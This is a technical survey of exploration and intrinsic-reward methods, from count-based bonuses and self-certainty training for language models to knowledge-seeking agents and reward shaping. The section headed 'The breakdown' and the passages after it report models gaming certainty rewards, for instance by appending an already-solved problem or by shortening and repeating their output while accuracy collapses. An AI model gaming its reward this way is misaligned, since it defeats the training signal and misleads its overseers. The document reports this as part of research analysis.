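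The coin-flip network of Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, needs neither cells nor a density model. Each time the agent visits a state, the method tosses a coin worth +1 or −1 and trains a network to predict the result from the state. The coin is random, so the best the network can do is to output the average of the past tosses for that state. After n tosses z₁, …, zₙ, the expected square of this average is

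E[((z₁ + … + zₙ)/n)²] = n/n² = 1/n

because each toss has a square of 1 and the products of different tosses average to zero. The square root of the network's squared output is therefore about 1/√n, the usual count-based bonus. One coin gives a very noisy estimate, so the method tosses many per visit and averages the squares.

Added noise hurt RND more than it hurt this method, both in a grid world and in Montezuma's Revenge. Lobel and colleagues had expected this, since count-based bonuses have guarantees for noisy environments that prediction-error bonuses lack.

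Several groups have applied the method to language models. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) feeds the network the last internal vector that a fixed language model computes for a prompt and its answer. *Count Counts* (2025) uses the estimated counts as a reward in training for reasoning, and *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) also uses the 1/√n bonus. Unlike a perplexity bonus, a count-based bonus fades with repetition even if the model keeps writing randomly. But it has the same problem as the cells, because the network can count two texts separately only if its input vectors distinguish them. Dai and colleagues object to such methods for this reason.

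### Adding entropy instead

Dai and colleagues also contrast their bonus with an entropy bonus. The entropy at a position depends on all the token probabilities there, so it is the same whichever token the model picks. If an algorithm adds it to the advantage, a confident error gets the same bonus as any other token would, and on average the term favours no token at that position.

The contrast is weaker when the objective itself includes an entropy term, as in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. That term already amounts to a bonus for the surprisal of each action, so the perplexity bonus differs mainly in its division by length, its cap and its decay.

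The plain entropy objective works poorly for long answers. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes this to the huge number of possible tokens and the length of the texts. Suppose extra randomness gives each token a one-in-a-thousand chance of being nonsense that ruins the answer. A 5,000-token answer would then have a 99.3% chance of containing at least one such token. The paper's method, SIREN, therefore applies the entropy term only to selected tokens, and the paper reports better results than earlier entropy-based methods.

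### Certainty as the only reward

The opposite approach rewards a model for being certain and uses no checking program at all. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which runs GRPO with the model's "self-certainty" in place of the checked reward:

self-certainty = average over positions of D(U ‖ p)

where p is the model's distribution over the next token and U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. Entropy minimisation, a related method, rewards low entropy at each position. Since H(p) = ln V − D(p ‖ U) for a vocabulary of V tokens, both methods reward distance from the uniform distribution, but they measure the divergence in opposite directions.

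The direction of the KL divergence affects which distributions count as certain. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the distribution (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.17 nats and a self-certainty of 2.08. The distribution (0.5, 0.4998, 0.0001, 0.0001) is close to a coin toss between two tokens and has an entropy of 0.69 nats, yet its self-certainty is higher, at 3.57. Self-certainty depends heavily on how little probability the model gives to the unlikely tokens.

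Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics benchmarks (GSM8K and MATH500) and two programming ones.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| GRPO with answer labels | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Intuitor, no labels | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

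Intuitor came close to GRPO in mathematics and beat it in programming, which neither had trained on. It also learned faster at first, scoring 81.1% on GSM8K after ten updates, compared with 75.8% for GRPO.

### How a model can improve without new information

The self-certainty reward contains no information about which answers are right, beyond what the model already has. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that rewards of this kind sharpen the distribution the model started with. A simple case illustrates the effect. Let the reward for an answer y be ln π₀(y), its log-probability under the starting model, and let training subtract β times the KL divergence of the new policy from the old. By the same argument as for the softmax policy, the best policy is

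π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(ln π₀(y)/β) = π₀(y)^(1 + 1/β)

so a smaller β gives a sharper distribution. The table applies this to two problems with three possible answers each.

| Starting probabilities | Right answer at the start | With β = 1 | With β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 0.5, wrong 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Right 0.3, wrong 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

Average accuracy over the two problems rises from 0.40 to 0.50, although the model gets worse at the second. Sharpening helps when the most probable answer is right often enough, and otherwise it reinforces errors.

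Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.2% on GSM8K because it produced repetitive nonsense when prompted in a chat format. Intuitor raised its score to 71.1%. The model can hardly have learned so much arithmetic from problems without answers, so it must have had most of the ability already. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports that rewards like Intuitor's help base models more than versions already trained to follow instructions, and attributes the difference to the base models' higher entropy.

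### The breakdown

Zhao and colleagues found that a model could exploit a self-certainty reward when a fixed copy of the original model scored its answers. After about 100 updates, the trained model learned to append an already solved problem to its answer, which raised its average certainty score while its accuracy collapsed. They saw no such exploitation in the same test when the current model scored its own answers. They also reported that training with self-certainty was stable, while training with entropy minimisation collapsed.

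Later experiments showed that training with self-certainty as the reward can also collapse. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Intuitor on three models. All three improved at first and then declined. For two of them, accuracy on validation problems fell to zero while self-certainty kept rising.

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared four certainty rewards with GRPO on 6,753 programming problems. Two of Intuitor's developers took part. The starting model had 1.5 billion parameters and already wrote long chains of reasoning. The table shows the model after 100 updates.

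| Measure | Near the start | Four certainty rewards | GRPO with tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | about 7,300 | 731–1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |
| Average surprisal per token, in nats | 1.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |

The rewards helped early on. With entropy minimisation, accuracy on LiveCodeBench peaked at 16.6% after 30 updates, above the 15.4% that GRPO reached after 100. With self-certainty, accuracy had fallen to 9.3% by update 200.

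A language model rewarded for certainty can easily become more certain by giving short or repetitive answers. A short answer avoids the many choices between plausible next steps involved in working through a hard problem, and once a text repeats a phrase, the next token is easy to predict. Similarly, SMiRL agents learned to end their Doom episodes early to return to a familiar state. The trained language models also became more certain of both correct and incorrect programs, which made certainty less useful for telling them apart.

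Zhao and colleagues had found that the 3B model's answers grew longer rather than shorter. But their model started with much less reasoning to cut, and they stopped training on code after 50 updates, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Jin and colleagues also tried certainty as a warm-up for GRPO. GRPO reached 15.1% when it started from the self-certainty model after 50 updates, about the same as without the warm-up, but only 12.0% when it started after 105 updates. A model trained on the gap between its two most probable tokens recovered to 14.2%.

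He and colleagues report that performance rose and then fell with every method they tested, and that the timing depended more on the starting model than on the engineering. They found small, specialised sets of problems safer. Jin and colleagues still saw a decline on a set of 279 problems, but it was slower.

Lu and colleagues propose SIF, a method with a stricter reward. It sorts the certainties of an answer's tokens from high to low and compares answers at several levels of this ranking. One answer beats another if it wins at enough levels, and it gets a reward only if it beats at least three quarters of the others. On one model, SIF raised average accuracy over 12 benchmarks from 24.0% to 39.2% by the end of training, compared with 34.5% for Intuitor at its best checkpoint. Choosing that checkpoint required validation problems with known answers, so a method that collapses if trained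 too long still needs some labels, or another reliable warning, to show when to stop.

### How opposite rewards can both help

CDE rewards a model for unlikely answers and Intuitor rewards it for certainty, yet both report better reasoning. In CDE, a program checks whether each answer is correct, and a cap keeps the bonus for unlikely answers from outweighing the result. The bonus only slows the loss of variety caused by rewarding answers that pass the check. Intuitor has no such check, so it uses the model's certainty to guess which answers are correct.

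How much randomness is useful also changes during training. Early in training, a base model writes many bad answers because it samples unlikely tokens, and becoming more certain removes them. Later, becoming more certain also removes correct alternatives. This fits the timing of the results, since Intuitor was ahead of GRPO after ten updates, while models with CDE's bonuses at first improved more slowly than those without and overtook them later. It also explains why both rewards have to end. CDE's bonus brought no average gain when its weight stayed constant, and certainty rewards destroyed the models' reasoning when training continued.

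These studies used different models and problems, so the explanation still needs a direct test. But the results don't imply that high or low surprisal is good in itself. A model can raise or lower the surprisal of its own text without learning anything about the problem.

### Five conditions for curiosity

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, 2026) argues that current language-model agents only sample at random and do not explore out of curiosity. A deployed model's weights stay fixed, so sampling at a higher temperature, searching a tree of possible answers or retrieving documents changes what the model receives or how a program samples from it, but not the function that turns a context into probabilities. The paper derives five conditions for curiosity from the older literature and gives behavioural tests for the first four.

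| Condition | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Predict the environment | The agent forecasts how the environment will respond to its actions | Compare forecasts made before acting with the results |
| 2. Update from interaction | Observations improve the forecasts within the episode | Errors on unseen responses fall more than for an agent without the observations |
| 3. Act to learn | The agent chooses actions partly by how much they should improve its forecasts | Between equally useful actions, it prefers the more informative one, unless the experimenter removes the intrinsic signal |
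| 4. Retain the improvement | What it learned outlasts the context window, the limited text the model can read at once | Accuracy survives clearing the context, but not clearing the agent's stored memory as well |
| 5. Choose what to investigate | The agent itself decides what to predict | None proposed |

The first four define a curious agent in a domain someone else has chosen. The fifth applies only to open-ended research. For example, an agent studying a new material might generate varied hypotheses and test them in any order, whereas a curious agent would predict the result of each possible experiment under each hypothesis, run the most informative experiment and use its conclusion to choose the next one.

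By this standard, CDE's perplexity bonus fails the first condition, because it measures the model's own output instead of the environment's response. The critic's bonus, which Amayuelas and colleagues do not discuss, comes closer to meeting it because it concerns the verdict. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that varied output can be useful but object to calling it curiosity.

Memory alone is not enough either. The agent Voyager stores and reuses programs it has written, but it makes no forecasts that could be scored or improved by its choice of actions. AlphaEvolve evolves programs towards a higher score, but it does not meet the fifth condition because people set the problem and decide how programs are scored.

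WorldLLM comes much closer. It keeps hypotheses about its environment in plain language, revises them after each observation and seeks out transitions they predict badly, all without changing the model's weights. Amayuelas and colleagues count it as an example of the first four conditions. They also cite AutoDiscovery for acting on what it expects to learn, but neither system fully meets the fifth condition.

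### Can a model be curious within its context window?

One of the three objections the paper answers is that agents with tools already interact with the world. Amayuelas and colleagues reply that interaction is necessary but not sufficient, and cite evidence that agents find useful information in their environment and then fail to act on it. Another objection is that reinforcement learning does change the weights, but it normally does so between episodes, too late to guide the next action. They see more promise in methods that move learning into the episode, such as training a model to carry out a learning algorithm as it reads.

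The most serious objection is that a model can learn within its context window, where its forecasts can improve as observations accumulate, much as Bayesian beliefs do. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that such learning can meet the first two conditions. They argue that it fails the third, because better forecasts do not by themselves make an agent choose informative actions, and the fourth, because the improvement disappears when the observations leave the window.

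This concession weakens the argument from fixed weights. An agent that presses button D and forecasts heads with probability (heads + 1)/(presses + 2) also applies a fixed function to a growing record, yet it is an exact Bayesian learner. It would count as curious if it also chose its buttons by information gain. Whether a system is curious therefore depends on how it chooses its actions, and a designer can add a way of choosing them without changing the weights, as WorldLLM shows.

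The fourth condition is harder to defend as part of the definition. An agent that investigates all four buttons within one context window and then loses its record has still explored them to learn. The condition makes more sense as a practical requirement for long investigations, where later experiments depend on results that no longer fit in the window.

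## What the best policy under each reward finds out

An agent can fail to explore because its training went wrong, or because its reward favours something other than exploration. Most experiments can't separate these two causes, but a theoretical analysis can, by assuming that the agent maximises its reward perfectly and working out what it would learn.

### Knowledge-seeking agents

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposes an agent whose only goal is to explore its world, so it needs no teacher to set rewards. The agent is idealized and has unlimited computing power. It assigns a probability to each world on a list of possible worlds, and it plans by considering every sequence of actions and observations. The list can include every world that a computer program could simulate, with simpler worlds getting a higher prior probability.

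Aslanides describes three such agents in *AIXIjs*, which differ only in their reward. The "Shannon" agent's reward is the surprisal of each observation, the "Square" agent's is the negative of the probability it gave to the observation, and the "Kullback–Leibler" agent's is information gain.

In a deterministic world there is no noise to subtract from surprisal, so surprisal and information gain lead to the same behaviour, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), an agent that seeks either one eventually does as well as possible by its own measure in every deterministic computable world. In a random world, the Shannon agent, which seeks surprisal, has the noisy TV problem.

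Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, therefore used information gain. They show that their agent doesn't count noise as information and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, where it could learn little more. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. Viteri and colleagues point out that this last result covers only what the agent could still do from its present situation, not opportunities it has already lost.

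Information-seeking can also help an agent that has a task, because even one that plans perfectly under its own beliefs may explore too little to find the best policy. Aslanides describes a remedy called BayesExp, which adds a burst of information-seeking whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold.

### Simulating what another agent would have seen

Viteri and colleagues compare policies from the moment the agent starts, so that the comparison includes lost opportunities. One policy explores at least as well as another if its history could be used to simulate what the other would have seen. It explores strictly better if the reverse is impossible.

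The simulation uses a decoder, a rule that turns one history into another and may toss coins. The decoder doesn't know which world is the actual one, so the same rule has to work in all of them. Its error in a given world is the total variation distance between the simulated and the real histories, meaning the largest difference in the probability of any event. The error of the best decoder is

error = smallest, over all decoders, of the largest error in any possible world

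The first policy passes the test if, for every finite stretch of the other policy's history, it can bring this error as close to zero as desired by collecting a long enough history of its own.

An agent can press button B, a known fair coin, or button C, whose wiring is unknown. After pressing C once, it can simulate any number of presses of either button, because it knows C's wiring and can toss its own coins for B. An agent that presses only B can't simulate a press of C, because its history looks the same for both possible wirings. Its decoder has to guess, and the best guess has an error of 1/2.

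The error also limits how much is lost by basing a decision on a simulation instead of the real history. If the decision's payoff is between 0 and 1, using a simulation with an error of 0.05 lowers the best expected payoff by at most 0.05.

Some policies can't be ranked this way. If an agent's first action reveals one of two unknown bits and it can never learn the other, then it can't simulate what it would have seen had it chosen the other bit. No policy explores this environment completely, so no reward can produce one that does.

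### An alarm that may never ring

The main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. When it starts, the agent chooses permanently between two modes:

- "Inspect" reveals at once whether the alarm will ever ring, then switches off a display.
- "Play" reveals nothing about the alarm but keeps the display on. The agent can choose which of two digits the display shows, and each digit appears in one of two random colours.

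In both modes, readings from the display alternate with readings of whether the alarm is ringing at that moment. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first reading, 1/8 to it ringing at the second, and so on.

Inspection is strictly better than play. An agent that inspects can simulate play by tossing coins for the colours and copying the alarm readings. It couldn't simulate the answer from inspection by playing, because the alarm may still ring however long it has been silent.

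The table shows the expected rewards in bits, calculated from this prior.

| Step | Surprisal, inspect | Surprisal, play | Information gain, inspect | Information gain, play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| First display reading | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First alarm reading | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| Second display reading | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second alarm reading | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
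| All steps, without discounting | 3 | unlimited | 2 | 2 |

An agent rewarded with surprisal always plays, whatever its discount factor. Play starts by showing a random label, which is at least as surprising as the answer from inspection. After that, the colours give the agent 1 bit of surprisal every time it reads the display, for ever.

A count-based bonus leads to the same choice. Viteri and colleagues give each observation a reward of 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times it has already appeared. Over 64 steps, an agent that inspects earns at most 16.6, because it sees nearly all zeros, while an agent that keeps choosing the same digit in play mode earns at least 19.5. When rewards are summed over 64 or more steps, every best policy plays.

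Empowerment, another intrinsic reward, measures how much influence an agent's actions can have on a later observation. It is the largest mutual information that the agent could create between a sequence of actions, chosen in advance, and the observation that follows them. In play mode, the agent's choice of digit gives it 1 bit of influence over each display reading. After inspection, the agent has no influence over the readings, so an agent rewarded for empowerment also plays.

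After ten silent alarm readings, the playing agent gives a later ring a probability of only about 1 in 1,000. Its error stays at 1/2 because the criterion uses the worst world, in which the alarm will ring but has not yet done so. Averaged over the agent's prior, the loss goes to zero over time.

In other examples, the losses do not disappear. DIAYN rewards an agent for learning several skills that an observer can tell apart by the states they reach. In an environment with five states, the policies that maximize this reward read an unknown fact at most half of the time, and the agent can't go back for it later. The three-state example for state-visitation entropy is similar.

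### Three bits in stages or four at once

A reward based on changes in belief can also favour the wrong policy. In another example, four unknown bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, determine which of 16 possible worlds is actual. One action reveals all four bits at once. The alternative reveals three, one at a time, and never reveals the fourth.

Viteri and colleagues compare four rewards for the change from an old belief q to a new belief p. Two of them, the Hellinger and absolute rewards, come from the 2013 paper by Orseau and colleagues.

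| Reward for each update | Four bits at once | Three in stages, γ = 1 | Three in stages, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits | 4 | 3 | 2.71 |
| Brier: Σ (p − q)² | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Hellinger: Σ (√p − √q)² | 1.50 | 1.76 | 1.59 |
| Absolute: Σ \|p − q\| | 1.88 | 3 | 2.71 |

The Hellinger and absolute rewards favour the three bits. The absolute reward is at most 2 for a single update. Ruling out half of the remaining worlds earns 1 each time, so an agent earns more by spreading what it learns over three such updates than by making one large update.

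Information gain and the Brier reward don't have this problem, because their intermediate steps cancel in the sum. Their expected totals therefore depend only on the agent's starting belief and its possible final beliefs. In the alarm environment, however, all four rewards favour inspection at every discount factor below 1.

### When more evidence always earns more

The cancellation leads to a general result. Let Ψ be a score for beliefs, and let the agent's total reward be the expected rise in Ψ from its first belief to its last:

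total reward = expected value of Ψ(final belief) − Ψ(first belief)

Viteri and colleagues prove that a strictly better explorer always gets a strictly higher total if three conditions hold:

- There are finitely many possible worlds.
- The agent's prior gives every world some probability.
- Ψ is continuous and strictly convex, which means that its average over two different beliefs is always higher than its value at their average.

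Information gain uses negative entropy as Ψ, and the Brier reward uses the sum of the squared probabilities. Both functions are strictly convex. Before the agent observes anything, its possible new beliefs average out to its old one, so evidence that can change its belief raises Ψ on average. For example, an agent that gives even odds to two possible wirings of button C has a sum of squares of 0.5. Pressing the button makes it certain of the wiring, which raises the sum to 1 whichever wiring it finds.

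The first two conditions limit how large the worst error can be for a given average error. If the least likely world has a probability of 1/16, an average error of 0.01 means that no world has an error above 0.16. The alarm environment has infinitely many worlds, with probabilities that shrink towards zero, so it has no such limit. The table for the alarm shows the consequence. Without discounting, the agent gains 2 bits whether it inspects or plays, so information gain no longer favours inspection. With any discount factor below 1, information gain favours inspection because inspection brings the first bit sooner.

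Discounting can also make the agent learn less. Suppose it can pull only one of two levers. The left one reveals one bit immediately, and the right one reveals that bit and another, both after ten steps. With γ = 0.9, the right lever is worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.70 bits, so the agent pulls the left one. The theorem applies only to undiscounted totals, but most practical agents discount.

The agent also needs information about which worlds are possible. Viteri and colleagues show how an ideal agent rewarded for compression progress can fail without it. In their example, one of two buttons reveals an unknown bit and the other gives a random bit. Either bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and every later observation repeats it. A compressor that isn't given information about which button is informative therefore can't base the reward on that difference. For any such compressor, at least one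 of the two possible wirings has a best policy under which the agent learns nothing about the unknown bit. The question remains open for compressors that are given the wiring.

### A score that nobody can compute in general

To avoid conditions on the prior, one can score simulation errors directly. Viteri and colleagues list finite experiments that an agent could carry out, T₁, T₂, and so on, and give each a positive weight w, with the weights adding up to 1. The score of a policy is

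J = 1 − Σ wⱼ × (error in simulating Tⱼ, given enough time)

With a suitable list, every strict improvement in exploration raises J, even with infinitely many worlds. If any policies can simulate everything, only those policies reach the maximum score of 1. Otherwise, the weights determine which evidence matters most.

However, no algorithm can compute this score for every policy. Suppose one action reveals an unknown bit and another just waits. A policy could run some computer program in the background, one step longer at each turn, and reveal the bit only once the program has halted. This policy scores the same as one that reveals the bit at once if the program halts, and the same as one that waits forever if it doesn't. Computing the score precisely enough would therefore show whether the program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program.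 It can still be easy to find a good policy, which here is to reveal the bit at once.

### A test in 22 small settings

Viteri and colleagues also compared computable versions of the score with existing rewards. They used 22 settings with four or eight possible worlds each and calculated the best three-step policies without training. One version of the score minimises the average error in simulating all 128 possible three-step plans, and another minimises the largest error. They tested the policies on the hardest of 32,768 four-step plans.

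The average-error version beat the Brier reward in 18 settings, tied in two and lost in two. But it lost in 15 settings, tied in one and won in six against a version of the largest-error policy that also had to earn at least as much Brier reward. So the way one combines the errors also matters.

Another comparison let the agents take more steps. The table shows the number of settings, out of 22, in which an agent's history was enough to simulate each of six fixed three-step policies with an error of at most 0.02.

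| Objective | Four steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 5 | 8 |
| Brier reward | 6 | 10 |
| Count-based bonus | 3 | 5 |
| Random actions | 1 | 4 |
| Average simulation error | 4 | 14 |
| Largest simulation error | 4 | 16 |

The new objectives did better only at five steps. Even at five steps, the average-error version tied with the Brier reward, at nine settings each, under a stricter limit of 0.01. These tests also favour the new objectives, because the tests measure the kind of error those objectives minimise. An earlier test on ten settings measured how well someone could guess facts about the world from the agent's history. In that test, an earlier form of the score never beat the Brier reward, tying with it on five settings and losing on five.

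Viteri and colleagues report these losses and don't claim that their score is better in general. They designed the presentation and the controls after looking at the 22 settings, and they didn't test whether an agent could learn to maximise the score. The theorems are better supported, because they have machine-checked proofs.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

An agent with a task needs to explore only as much as helps it perform the task, and its exploration bonus shouldn't change its final behavior. *Exploration Potential* (2016) argues that information gain and pseudo-counts don't account for where the task's rewards might be.

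Lidayan and colleagues treat an intrinsic reward as reward shaping, which adds rewards to guide an agent. They apply the shaping to what the agent knows as well as where it is, and define its full state as its physical state plus its entire history. The value of this state combines the value of the information in the history with the value of opportunity, which is what the agent could expect from its physical state if it had learned nothing yet. Prediction error is meant to signal the value of information, while SMiRL's reward signals that unpredictable places may offer less opportunity than the agent assumes.

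The shaping uses a potential φ(h), a number that says how desirable a history h is. At step t, the agent receives the bonus

γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

Suppose φ is the number of different rooms visited so far and γ = 0.99. Entering a fourth room then brings 0.99 × 4 − 3 = 0.96, and each further step in familiar rooms costs 0.04. When the agent adds up its discounted bonuses, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so after T steps the sum is

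γᵀφ(h_T) − φ(h₀)

If φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. The total bonus is then −φ(h₀) for every way of exploring, so it can't change which way is best for the task. Lidayan and colleagues use this to train learning algorithms without favouring those that are good only at collecting bonuses.

An ordinary reinforcement learner needs a stricter condition because it looks for a policy based on the physical state alone. Lidayan and colleagues prove that the bonus is safe for such a learner if the potential φ is bounded and never falls. Such a potential must level off, after which every action brings nearly the same bonus. In their experiment with 100 levers, the number of levers tried so far meets the condition because it can't fall or exceed 100. The sum of all past prediction errors doesn't meet it, because a noisy screen makes the sum grow without limit.

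The guarantee covers the policy the agent ends up with, but not how well it explores while learning. A potential that counts the different images seen on a noisy screen, up to 10,000, is also bounded and never falls, but it can keep an agent watching the screen for a long time. With no extrinsic reward, a bounded potential gives every way of exploring the same total reward, so a perfect maximiser would have no reason to prefer one over another. Such bonuses help real learners because those learners estimate value poorly.

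The best exploration for a task can also leave much unknown. In an example from Lidayan and colleagues, a caterpillar hatches on a weed that it can eat. A nearby bush has a 10% chance of being a better source of food, but going there uses energy. If the caterpillar discounts the future heavily, its best policy is to stay on the weed and never find out whether the bush is better. By the simulation criterion, a caterpillar that checks the bush explores strictly better, although it can expect a lower return.
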